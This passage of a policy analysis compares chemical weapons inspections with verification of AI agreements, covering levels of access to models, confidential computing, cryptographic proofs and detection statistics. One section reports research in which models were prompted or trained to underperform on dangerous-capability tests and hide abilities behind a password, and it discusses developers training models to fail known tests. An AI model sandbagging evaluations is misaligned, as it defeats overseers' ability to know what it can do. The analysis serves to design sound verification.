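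But both laboratories serve the government under inspection. Smithson notes that other countries would doubt an American analysis of an American sample, just as Washington would doubt tests that a suspected cheat ran in its own laboratories. Senator Joseph Biden said the ban "opens a huge loophole" for countries that might violate the treaty. American officials had suggested giving the inspectors a mobile laboratory, but the other members would have had to approve this. The Commerce Department later arranged to use the Army's mobile laboratory to confirm results at American plants, which made a second test easier to obtain but did not make it more independent.

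The case against the ban on sending samples abroad is stronger, mainly because of how it combines with blinding. A company can limit inspectors to part of the result on site, and the law then leaves the full analysis to the company's own government. If a country insisted on the ban, the OPCW could send that country's laboratories coded samples mixed with decoys whose contents only the OPCW knew. It could then detect a laboratory that reported every sample as clean. The OPCW could also keep one sealed portion of the sample in joint custody until both sides accepted the result.

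### The dispute over diluted chemicals

Sampling at an ordinary plant begins only after the company has declared the plant, and the company may not have to declare a diluted chemical. Congress had raised the informally agreed concentration below which Schedule 3 chemicals need not be declared from 30% to 80%. A plant that makes 100 tonnes a year of a mixture that is 75% a Schedule 3 chemical produces 75 tonnes of that chemical, well above the 30 tonnes at which plants must normally declare it. The plant must declare this production under a 30% limit but not under an 80% limit.

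In 2000 the members settled on a 30% limit for Schedule 3 chemicals and for the weapons ingredients in Schedule 2, so the American figure did not become the international standard. Agreement on the toxic agents in Schedule 2 took until 2009, when the OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low-Concentration Limits* set a much stricter rule. Mixtures containing 1% or less of these agents need no declaration, and those containing up to 10% are exempt only if the plant handles small amounts in a year.

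Members then had to write these limits into their own laws "as soon as practicable". The OPCW's *Fifteenth Survey on the Implementation of Decision C-14/DEC.4* (2025) shows that the organisation was still checking their progress more than 15 years later. An AI agreement that counts chips or training operations will face similar disputes over what to count, and should set the numbers before it takes effect.

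### How often inspectors sample, and what has leaked

For years the argument about blinding was largely theoretical. According to an OPCW paper for the 2003 review conference, inspectors had used the organisation's own analytical equipment in only one industry inspection. The treaty makes sampling compulsory at Schedule 2 plants, but several governments claimed it was voluntary. In July 2006 the OPCW began an 18-month trial to make sampling more common. By about 2014 it was carrying out eight to ten sampling missions a year, and some companies still required the restricted mode.

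The known record on leaks is good. Tucker reported in 2007 that the OPCW had handled vast amounts of confidential information without any significant breach, and called the industry's fear of sampling exaggerated. The International Atomic Energy Agency had a similar record. As of 1993, no member state or plant operator had ever complained of a stolen trade secret.

This is reasonable evidence that an international body can protect documents. The evidence is weaker for samples, because inspectors had taken so few at commercial plants by 2007. A careful thief may also leave no trace, and a company that suspects a leak may not want to disclose it. The record justifies trying open analysis at a few plants that volunteer, but not yet requiring it at every plant.

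### A rule for restricted instruments

An agreement that restricts what an instrument reports should also let inspectors test the instrument and get a fuller analysis when the result is unclear. Some of the test samples have to contain a forbidden chemical, because a broken instrument that always reports "no" will pass any test without such samples. If five of 20 samples contain the chemical, that instrument is right 75% of the time but misses all five.

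Before the first inspection, the agreement should define what counts as an unclear answer, such as a weak match, a failed test or a result that conflicts with the company's records. It should also state who can request the fuller analysis, where it will happen and the deadline.

The restricted instrument would also miss an unlisted agent, giving a clear "no". Inspectors should therefore also send some samples with clear results, chosen at random, for full analysis. If they sent 10% of them, and the full analysis always recognised the agent, a violator whose plant supplied ten samples would have a 65% chance of being caught. The host's secrets would stay protected for the other 90% of samples with clear results.

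The same approach would work for a device that reports only whether a training run stayed under an agreed limit. Inspectors could first test it on several small jobs, some exceeding a scaled-down limit. The host would keep a sealed copy of the full records from real runs, as chemical inspectors keep spare portions of a sample. Unclear results, and a few clear ones, would go to a data centre both sides trusted for checking.

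## Evaluating a model without taking it away

Chemical inspectors can learn a good deal about a plant from a small liquid sample. AI inspectors cannot take a comparable sample of a model, because a copy of its weights is the whole model. They therefore have to evaluate the model while the developer keeps control of the weights, and what they can conclude depends largely on how much access to the weights the developer gives them.

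### Five levels of access

The table starts with the access that intrudes least on the developer.

| Access | What stays secret | What inspectors can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The developer runs the tests and reports the results | Almost everything, including the model's answers | What the developer claims |
| Inspectors send questions over a network | Weights, code and training methods | The model on the other end can do at least what they saw it do |
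| Inspectors run tests on the developer's premises | Weights, if nobody carries out a copy | Roughly what the model can do, including without its safety training |
| Both sides use a mutually verified data centre, and only agreed results leave | Weights from the inspectors, tests from the developer | A known set of weights produced these results on the agreed tests |
| Inspectors receive the weights | Training data and some methods | As much as current testing can establish |

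California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies mainly on reported results. Large developers have to publish summaries of their own risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) expect the state's choices in applying the law to affect AI governance elsewhere. Reported results would be more credible if developers also had to keep every test transcript and commit to the full set before inspectors asked for a few at random. This would expose a score that did not match the answers, but it would not show whether the developer had tested a weaker model.

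With remote queries, inspectors choose the questions and read the answers themselves. If the model writes working attack code, they know it can. If it refuses or fails, they cannot tell whether it lacks the ability, a filter blocked the answer, or the developer connected them to another model. The developer also takes a risk, because a rival can train its own model on large numbers of answers.

On the developer's premises, inspectors can ask for a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. They can also give it tools, or train it briefly on similar tasks to see whether hidden abilities appear. The weights stay on the developer's machines, but a skilled visitor would learn something about how the company works, as the Monsanto engineer did in the trial at Luling. The developer's machines could also record the inspectors' tests.

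A mutually verified data centre reveals less to inspectors than a visit does, but it is more intrusive in one respect, because a copy of the weights has to leave the developer's building. If the centre's security failed, the developer could not make the weights secret again.

Inspectors who hold the weights can repeat any test, retrain the model and search for abilities that appear only when the prompt contains a secret phrase. A developer that keeps its weights private is very unlikely to give them to a rival government. Some Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone can already test those. A rule requiring developers to give inspectors their weights would therefore burden American companies much more than Chinese ones.

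A first agreement could use remote queries for most models and visits to the developer for the few most capable ones. The fourth level offers the best balance of secrecy and evidence, but nobody has yet built the kind of centre it requires.

### The inspectors' own secrets

A good test of whether a model can help make a nerve agent contains the questions a poisoner would ask, along with the right answers. If the test leaked, it could help criminals, or show a rival which attacks a government fears or knows how to carry out. Under the American executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the government is to share the results of its classified cyber tests with developers only "as appropriate".

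A developer that knows the test tasks can also train its model to fail them. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 dangerous tasks, and the developer has seen half of them. If the developer trains the model to fail that half, the score drops to about 30, although the model may be just as dangerous on tasks outside the test. Inspectors should draw each test from a large pool and retire any task that the developer may have seen.

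Harack and colleagues list "transparent infrastructure; secret test content" among their best practices for verification. Both sides would examine the machines and the program that runs the tests, but the questions would stay secret. The developer might then worry that a question contained hidden instructions for smuggling out the weights. The best protection is a strict limit on how much information the tests can output. Three hundred pass-or-fail results carry at most 300 bits, while a model with a trillion eight-bit weights contains 8 trillion bits. A few bits could still reveal a valuable fact, such as whether the model contains information about a particular military project, so the developer should be able to examine the questions afterwards if both sides agree to retire them.

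### Confidential computing

Confidential computing uses features of a processor to keep data secret even from the person who operates the machine. An evaluation could work like this:

1. The processor sets aside a protected area and encrypts what it stores in memory there.
2. It calculates a short fingerprint of the program in that area and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in.
3. The developer and the inspectors check the signature, then compare the fingerprint with that of a program they have both read and approved.
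4. If everything matches, the developer sends the weights and the inspectors send the tests, each encrypted so that only the protected area can read them.
5. The program runs the tests, releases the agreed results and deletes the rest.

In a trial with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, the nonprofit OpenMined showed that two parties could test a model without revealing their data to each other. The trial used GPT-2, a small model from 2019 whose weights are public, and a set of biology questions that was not sensitive, so neither party had a real secret to protect.

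Confidential computing slows a model only slightly. Researchers at Phala Network, which sells such services, measured a slowdown of under 7% for typical queries on NVIDIA's H100 chip in 2024. Large models run on many chips at once, so the links between chips need protection too. NVIDIA added encryption for those links in its later Blackwell generation.

Security is a much bigger problem. In October 2025, a team including researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University described an attack called TEE.fail. They built a device for under $1,000 that sat between a server's processor and its memory, and used it to extract signing keys from Intel and AMD processors. With such keys, an attacker could forge the reports in step 2 and make an unprotected NVIDIA chip look protected. The attack requires physical access to the server, and Intel and AMD do not promise that their products will withstand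 attacks of that kind. A government hosting an inspection has physical access and far more money to spend than the researchers did.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* had already warned that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. Confidential computing on the developer's own machines therefore protects well against a careless employee but offers little assurance against tampering by a government. It would be more useful in a building where guards from both sides can stop anyone from opening the servers.

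### Cryptographic proof

A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof lets inspectors check that a particular model produced an answer, without having to trust a chip. The developer first gives the inspectors a string of characters that commits it to the model's weights without revealing them. The inspectors send a question, and the model answers. The developer's computer then turns the model's arithmetic into a long system of equations and calculates a short proof that the answer satisfies them. The inspectors check the proof against the question, the answer and the string. If it is valid, the committed weights produced the answer, and the inspectors have learned nothing else about them.

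Producing the proof takes far more computing than producing the answer. A 2025 paper on a system called zkGPT reported that it could prove one run of GPT-2 in under 25 seconds. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, a model a thousand times as large would need about seven hours per run. A test in which the model uses tools to work through a long task can involve thousands of runs. Most proof systems also work with whole numbers, so the developer has to base the proof on a slightly rounded version of its model.

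Inspectors could save work by asking for proofs of only a random sample of answers, after the developer has committed to all the answers. If another model had written 5% of them, 60 proofs would expose the substitution with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. At seven hours each, the proofs would take about 420 hours of computing, which the developer could spread over many machines. Proofs are already practical for small models and could become practical for spot checks on large ones, but they are not yet practical for a full evaluation with long tasks.

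### Is it the model in use?

Neither method shows that the developer uses the model it submitted. A company could offer a weaker model for testing and keep a stronger one for its customers, its own researchers or the army. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests comparing the code and weights used in the evaluation with those used in training or deployment. Servers in daily use would report a fingerprint of the weights they had loaded, and inspectors would compare it with the fingerprint from the test. If 2% of a developer's servers ran an untested model and inspectors checked 100 servers at random, they would have an 87% chance of finding at least one, provided no reports were falsified.

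Changing a single weight alters the fingerprint, so inspectors cannot tell from a new fingerprint whether the developer has corrected a spelling habit or taught the model to design pathogens. Developers change their models too often for inspectors to repeat every test after each change. The agreement should state which changes require a new evaluation, for example any further training that uses more than 1% of the original compute.

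The evaluation should also cover changes that do not alter the model's weights. A model can do more with a web browser, more time to work or a hundred copies of itself to share a task, but its fingerprint stays the same. The developer should therefore declare the tools and settings it uses, and inspectors should test the model with the most powerful combination.

A model used only inside the company is the hardest case, because inspectors have no public service to compare it with. They would learn of such a model only from declared training runs and chip records. If those records are incomplete, inspectors could evaluate every declared model perfectly and still learn nothing about the missing one.

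### Drawing out what a model can do

Even when testers have the right model, they measure only what it did in that test, with those instructions. A model may fail because its safety training makes it refuse, because the testers wrote a poor prompt or because they gave it only one try. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, a tester who tries once will probably see it fail, but a criminal who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success.

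Developers can also make a model do badly on tests. In 2024 van der Weij and colleagues instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to underperform on tests of dangerous knowledge, and the models did so while keeping their scores on ordinary tests. They also trained models to hide particular abilities unless the user supplied a password. An inspector who asked questions over a network would have had little chance of noticing. Training the model briefly on similar tasks can bring out some hidden abilities, which is a strong argument for testing on the developer's premises or in a shared data centre.

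Inspectors can also require the developer to commit to its own best scores before they begin. If the developer's engineers got the model to solve 40% of a set of tasks and the inspectors got it to solve only 15%, the inspectors have missed some of what the model can do. A dishonest developer would submit low scores, but its staff would then have to keep two sets of records.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that better security would probably not be enough, because the science of evaluation is young and many important properties may remain hard to verify. This matters most for a treaty that depends on showing that a model lacks an ability. Inspectors would have much less to verify if an agreement only required developers to run certain tests.

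### New dangers and hidden margins

A fixed list of tests has the same flaw as a chemical instrument that reports only listed agents. If two governments agree on tests for cyber attacks and nerve agents, and a new model is very good at manipulating financial markets, the inspectors will report that it passed. Negotiating a new list could take longer than developing the next model.

The governments could instead agree on the subjects and on which results the inspectors may take away, and let the inspectors write the questions. They could also reserve perhaps a fifth of each session for subjects the inspectors choose. Developers would fear that a rival might use this part to study their commercial strengths. Letting inspectors take away only a few broad results from it would reduce this risk, and a joint panel could later examine whether the questions had a legitimate purpose.

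Reporting only a pass or a fail protects the developer but hides how close the model came to the limit. Suppose a model fails the evaluation if it solves at least half of the dangerous tasks. A model that solves 5% and another that solves 49% both pass, though a minor update could make the second fail. A model can also pass by chance. On a set of 100 tasks, a model whose true success rate is 55% will solve fewer than 50 about 13% of the time.

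Reporting scores in bands would reduce disputes over a single unlucky session, though the developer would reveal a little about its progress. The program could report whether the score was below 20%, between 20% and 40%, or higher. A score in the band just under the limit would lead to a second test with new questions.

### How many tests are enough

Some evaluations measure how often a model does something forbidden, such as giving usable instructions for a weapon. If the model never does so during the tests, inspectors still cannot conclude that it never will. Suppose it fails in this way with probability p. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence:

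p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Tests without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 300 tests without a failure, the model may still fail on up to about 1% of requests. If people send it a million such requests in a year, that would be 10,000 failures. If only 30 tests are allowed and all are clean, the possible failure rate rises to about 10%, or 100,000 failures. A single failure in 300 tests raises the possible rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

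The formula assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the requests the model will receive. Thirty questions reworded ten times each make 300 tests, but inspectors may learn little more from them than from the original thirty. Attackers also look for unusual requests, and one who spends weeks searching for a phrasing that works may succeed against a model with a very low average failure rate.

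A developer may ask for a cap on the number of tests to limit what a rival learns, but limiting the results that inspectors see would protect it better. Thirty separate pass-or-fail results can reveal up to 30 bits of information. The total number of failures in 3,000 tests reveals less than 12 bits, because it can take only 3,001 values. It is also stronger evidence. If no test fails, the true failure rate could still be about 10% after 30 tests, but only about 0.1% after 3,000. The extra tests mostly require more machine time. If each test takes ten minutes, 3,000 tests need 500 hours, or ten hours on 50 copies of the model. Inspectors would need to see more than the total only if it was above zero.

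### Who has access now

The European Union has some of the strongest legal powers to evaluate models. Article 92 of its AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, through a remote interface or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate it. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

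China reviews models before their public release. Since 2023 its rules have required a security assessment for generative AI services that could influence public opinion, although the tests largely concern banned content.

American arrangements are voluntary. Under the June order, a developer can ask the government whether a model is a "covered frontier model", which the director of the National Security Agency decides. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order requires protection for the developer's intellectual property and rules out a compulsory licence. The government completed the detailed framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier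 AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to accept high-stakes AI solely on trust in institutions.

On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes its four layers. Each company is to:

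- monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use;
- give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works;
- bring in "an independent external auditor or evaluator";
- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports.

The external auditor assesses whether the company's controls work as intended. This is narrower than finding out what the model can do, so an auditor could approve well-run controls even if nobody had noticed the model's most dangerous ability. The text does not specify whether auditors will see weights, query the model or read documents. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the text also suggests lawmakers might later turn the steps into law.

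Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but nobody announced a way to enforce it. In early December the companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and so would gain from stricter rules, but the question is fair because each developer hires the firm that will judge it.

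National AI institutes test models more directly. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has tested leading developers' models before release by voluntary agreement. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the center's staff have been asked to report informally to a White House office, and this has raised concerns about its independence. A foreign government would have even more reason than an American critic to doubt a certificate from a centre that answered to the president's staff.

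### Why a rival would be different

These arrangements show that developers can let outsiders test valuable models, but they are weak evidence that the same developers, or their governments, would admit testers from a rival state.

A company that opens its model to its own government keeps the protection of its own courts. It may also gain a customer, help against hackers or a reason for legislators to leave it alone, and the government usually wants it to succeed. None of this applies when the testers come from a rival country. The American order that gives the US government access also lists protecting American technology from "exploitation and theft by adversaries" among its aims, so it is also meant to keep China out.

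Even an ally's access depended on American consent. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes an official as explaining, "Because they're American companies". The stated aim was to secure American systems first, and Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that the administration had dropped the request. Britain recovered its access within about three weeks, but it is one of America's closest allies and had tested such models for years, advantages China would not have.

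The EU's powers are better evidence, because they subject American companies to a foreign authority. But a developer that refuses can lose money or customers in Europe. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, so Beijing cannot threaten them with comparable losses. Unlike China, the EU is also not a military rival of the United States.

A direct trial would be more convincing. Chinese testers could evaluate an American model, and American testers a Chinese one, under the same rules about what they could take out of the room. Both could begin with models whose weights are already public, so that a mistake would do no harm, then move to an older private model. A government that refused the second step would show the other that it objected to the testers rather than the method.

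## How much assurance the compromises cost

Inspectors catch a violation only if every step in a series succeeds. A government has to request an inspection of the right site, and the inspection must not be blocked. Some evidence has to survive until the team gets in. The inspectors have to look in the right part of the site, their instrument has to show what is there, and the other members have to accept the finding. A concession to the host usually weakens one of these steps, and how much assurance is lost depends on how well the others work.

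### The chain of detection

The estimated chance of catching a violation is the product of the chances of success at each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. The inputs below are invented, except the 69%, which comes from the earlier case of five forbidden items and eight open zones out of forty.

| Step | Chance of success | Overall chance if this step never failed |
|---|---|---|
| A government requests an inspection of the right site | 0.5 | 20% |
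| Nobody blocks the inspection | 0.9 | 11% |
| Evidence survives the delay | 0.5 | 20% |
| Inspectors look in the right place | 0.69 | 14% |
| The instrument reports the violation | 0.8 | 12% |
| Members accept the finding | 0.8 | 12% |

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.69 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.10, or about 10%

Opening all forty zones would raise the overall chance from 10% to about 14%. Either a guaranteed request or evidence that always survived would alone raise it to about 20%. With these inputs, inspectors would gain more from arriving before anyone could remove the evidence than from entering every zone.

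The result changes if the violation is small enough to fit in one zone. Random selection then picks that zone only 20% of the time, and the overall chance of detection falls to about 3%. Full access would raise that chance to 14%.

With a 10% chance of detection, a clean record is weak evidence of compliance. Members who initially put the chance of a violation at 50% should lower their estimate only to about 47%.

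Repeated inspections raise the chance of catching a violation, but by less than one might expect. The table below covers a violation that continues for years, with inspectors getting one chance a year to catch it. In the middle column, each year is independent of the others. The last column is based on a single political decision that holds for every year: in half of all cases governments request an inspection every year, and in the other half they never do.

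| Years | Every year independent | Same decision on requests every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 33% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% |

The last column can never exceed 50%. Repeating inspections helps with steps that depend on luck, such as which rooms the inspectors draw, but not when the same cause defeats every inspection, as when a blinded instrument cannot show an unlisted agent. A first visit that raises suspicions may also help the inspectors by making governments more willing to request another.

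### What inspectors missed in Syria

Syria is the best available test of the whole chain, because inspectors have been learning since 2025 what they missed. In August 2013 government forces killed about 1,400 people with sarin in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and Syria, under Russian pressure, joined the CWC that September. Syria declared 1,308 tonnes of chemical weapons, according to Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Other members destroyed the declared chemicals that left the country in 2014, and inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities, according to the OPCW's monthly report for May, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

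Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was incomplete. Starting in 2014, OPCW staff listed 26 unresolved issues with it, and by May 2026 they had settled seven. Chemical attacks also continued. Sarin killed more than 80 people at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and chlorine killed about 43 at Douma a year later.

No member requested a challenge inspection. Other bodies investigated Syria instead. A Declaration Assessment Team questioned Syria about gaps in its declaration, while a Fact-Finding Mission established whether attackers had used chemicals, but not who was responsible. A joint body of the OPCW and the United Nations investigated who was responsible, and in 2018 members gave that task to a new Investigation and Identification Team. The team's fifth report attributes a chlorine attack in October 2016 to a Syrian air force helicopter and names 35 people who were injured. It was published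 in January 2026, more than nine years after the attack. These investigations could establish a violation only after an attack, and they concentrated on the places attacked rather than on the sites where the weapons were made and stored.

The OPCW had a special mandate to inspect the Barzah research centre near Damascus twice a year, with unrestricted access to every building and room. In January 2017 it gave Syria ten days' notice of the first visit. Syria postponed the visit, citing security, and inspectors got in more than five weeks after the original notice. They did not see every area, and Greengarden found no explanation in the OPCW's report. Inspectors found no listed chemicals on this visit or the next.

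In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed Barzah and two other sites. Greengarden argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection, since they knew enough about the sites to choose them as targets. The treaty's five-day limit would have been better than five weeks, if Syria had respected it. Greengarden also expects that a record of departing vehicles would have stopped the government from moving weapons out unnoticed, but a cheating host could falsify that record.

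After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new government gave inspectors documents and access, and former weapons experts agreed to interviews. In May 2026 the inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, and that Syria had arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages. Abdulghany of the Syrian Network for Human Rights calls the 2013 declaration a "deliberate fraud" in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* The OPCW's report refers more cautiously to gaps, discrepancies and inconsistencies.

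By August inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). The full inventory may never be known. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Arms Control Today that he did not expect a completely accurate declaration. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Katoub partly blamed Israeli air strikes and the regional war for this.

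Even a cooperative government could not stop evidence from disappearing. In August 2025 former experts told the OPCW of 75 undeclared cylinders near Aleppo, but safety and security conditions delayed the visit until late January, by which time the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said they had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed by a scrapyard. More than a dozen large storage containers at the site were also empty, according to the OPCW's February 2026 report, though the team could still take samples from them.

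### How much of the loss came from managed access

The table sets out which steps failed in Syria and the most likely cause of each failure.

| What happened | Step | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Syria left weapons and sites out of its declaration | Finding the right site | Missing intelligence |
| Governments did not request a challenge inspection | Request | Politics |
| The first Barzah visit came five weeks after notice | Survival of evidence | War, or the host's control of timing |
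| Inspectors did not see all of Barzah | Looking in the right place | Unknown |
| Tests looked for listed chemicals, but most attacks used chlorine, which is unlisted | Instrument | The treaty's lists |
| Russia disputed the OPCW's findings | Acceptance | Politics |

Managed access accounts for very little of this. On paper, inspectors in Syria had more access than a challenge inspection would have given them, because the UN Security Council had demanded "immediate and unfettered access" to any site. But the inspectors did not know about all the sites. The OPCW now has information that more than 100 places besides the 26 declared ones may have been involved in chemical weapons work.

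Other members were also slow to respond. They waited until July 2020 to give Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and facilities and settle the open questions. Syria did none of this, and members suspended its voting rights in April 2021. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports that Syria regained them in July 2026.

Iraq in the 1990s is a check on this reading, because managed access did not limit inspectors there and Iraq could not lawfully refuse them. After the Gulf War the Security Council gave them a right to enter any site, and they could inspect several at once so that officials could not steer them. Iraq obstructed them anyway, and their unlimited access was of little use once governments stopped enforcing it. In *Non-Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003), Zanders, Hart and colleagues describe a Security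 Council too divided to respond. In February 1998 the UN Secretary-General agreed to special restrictions on inspecting presidential sites, and by December the inspectors had left.

Political and intelligence failures can both prevent an inspection from starting, but they need different remedies. In the invented example, suppose the 50% chance of a request is the product of a 62.5% chance that a government suspects the right site and an 80% chance that it is then willing to ask. If governments were always willing to ask, the overall chance of detection would rise from 10% to 12%. If they always knew the right site, it would rise to 16%. Quotas that make requests routine would make governments more willing to ask, but wouldn't help them find hidden sites.

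We cannot infer from the Syrian case how much assurance inspectors would lose through managed access in a better-informed regime. If intelligence were good and inspection requests were routine, closed rooms and covered equipment could become the main obstacle, particularly for inspectors looking for something small.

### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but was left without an inspection system when a compromise to add one was rejected. Negotiators had spent six and a half years drafting an inspection protocol, and their chairman, Tibor Toth, produced a 218-page compromise text in 2001. Pearson, Dando and Sims record in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* that statements on behalf of more than 50 of the roughly 55 states involved supported using this text as the basis for agreement.

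The United States rejected the biological weapons protocol on 25 July 2001. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that it would put national security and business secrets at risk. *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) explains that even a plant's capacity or equipment layout could help a competitor. The protocol included protections, but companies would have had to use them constantly and still could not be sure what inspectors might infer. The United States also had the largest biodefence programme that any participant had described, and so had the most military secrets to lose.

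The Americans objected on grounds of secrecy, but Mahley also argued that inspections would not work. The United States had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant facilities, and they changed often. States would declare an almost random selection of their facilities, and inspectors would visit a random selection of those. To take invented numbers, if a country had 10,000 facilities, declared 500 and received ten visits a year, any one facility would have a 0.1% annual chance of a visit. A violator could lower the risk further by working at an undeclared site. Mahley said American officials had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even those would not produce reliable information.

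This second argument is the stronger one. If it is right, the protocol's concessions to secrecy gave up little assurance, because there was little to lose. That would not make the protocol worthless. The former ambassador James Leonard had told a congressional hearing two weeks earlier that completing the imperfect protocol would still improve American security, according to the record published with Mahley's testimony, *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001). Visits might have deterred some states or established a habit of openness, though neither benefit is easy to measure.

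The United States promised other ideas, but two decades later the convention still had no inspectors. American secrecy was not the only obstacle. Mahley quotes one delegation that wanted to delete references to protecting business information, and also quotes a demand that members dissolve their separate export controls. The talks might therefore have failed even without the American decision.

How far Mahley's argument applies to AI depends on what an agreement limits. Mahley thought inspections could work for chemical weapons because the important ingredients came from a limited number of recognisable plants, so finding an undeclared plant would itself raise questions. Large AI data centres are similar in this respect. Small projects that adapt an existing model are more like biology, because the work can be done with ordinary equipment in many places. An agreement that tried to inspect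 all such projects would probably fail for the reasons Mahley gave, however much access it allowed.

### Who took the samples at Parchin

In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accepted a concession that sounded much worse than it probably was. It wanted to examine a building at Parchin, an Iranian military complex where it suspected past work on nuclear weapons. Under a confidential arrangement, it let Iranian staff swipe surfaces with cloths to collect traces for analysis. The agency's head, Yukiya Amano, confirmed this after visiting the building on 20 September, but said the agency could vouch for the samples. He also said in *IAEA Director General's Remarks to the Press on Visit to Iran* that agency experts had monitored the process.

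The dispute was largely about whether inspectors had to be physically present. Iran's atomic energy spokesman said they had not been, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA Visit to the Parchin Site* gives the same account. *Iran Submits Samples from Parchin to IAEA* (Erdbrink and Sanger, 2015) reports that the agency had relied on video, still cameras and GPS tracking.

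Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, thought in *Environmental Sampling in Iran* (2016) that sampling by the host need not compromise the result. He points out that inspectors' clothes can carry traces from another country, so a host has an honest reason to keep them from touching anything. Several laboratories would analyse the swipes separately, and their results would have to match. But he assumed that inspectors would supply the kits, watch directly and seal the bags themselves, which is a stricter procedure than the one Iran described.

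Tero Varjoranta, Amano's deputy, said that states' own staff had taken samples in 40 other cases, according to Radio Zamaneh's *Nuclear agency approves sample protocols at Iranian site*. The Los Angeles Times' *UN agency* (2015) reports that Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the agency, knew of no other case in which a country suspected of weapons work had taken its own samples during the investigation. Both can be right, because the 40 cases may have been routine ones in which the host was not suspected of weapons work.

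The delay did more obvious damage. Satellite images had shown extensive work at the building since early 2012, and when Amano finally entered, it held no equipment and showed signs of recent renovation. He had repeatedly told the agency's board that this work undermined verification. Even perfect sampling could not recover any evidence the work had removed. The agency's final assessment that December still found that the samples and satellite images did not support Iran's account of the building's purpose. The inspection was therefore of some use, but it could not settle what had happened there.

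Secrecy also made the procedure harder to defend, because Amano could not publish it. *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on AP Report on Parchin* (2015) says the agency had a legal duty to keep hundreds of such arrangements confidential. Outsiders therefore argued about a leaked draft. Publishing the camera positions and custody rules might have revealed little about the site and made the result easier to accept.

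### Was the compromise worthwhile?

American critics of the CWC argued in the 1990s that its inspectors could never catch a determined violator, and the Syrian case largely proves them right about undeclared weapons. The inspectors doubted Syria's declaration for more than a decade and found the hidden munitions only after a change of government. A violator can also cite a clean inspection as evidence of innocence, which makes weak inspections worse than none if other governments accept that evidence.

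In Syria, though, the OPCW regularly reported that it could not consider Syria's declaration accurate and complete, so it did not create that illusion, and governments that did nothing knew about the gap. The critics also tended to blame the retreat from unlimited inspection, but Iraq had accepted unlimited inspection on paper and obstructed it for years.

Weak detection can still deter some governments. Suppose a successful violation is worth G to a government and getting caught costs it L. If the chance of detection is p, cheating has a negative expected value only when:

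p × L > (1 − p) × G

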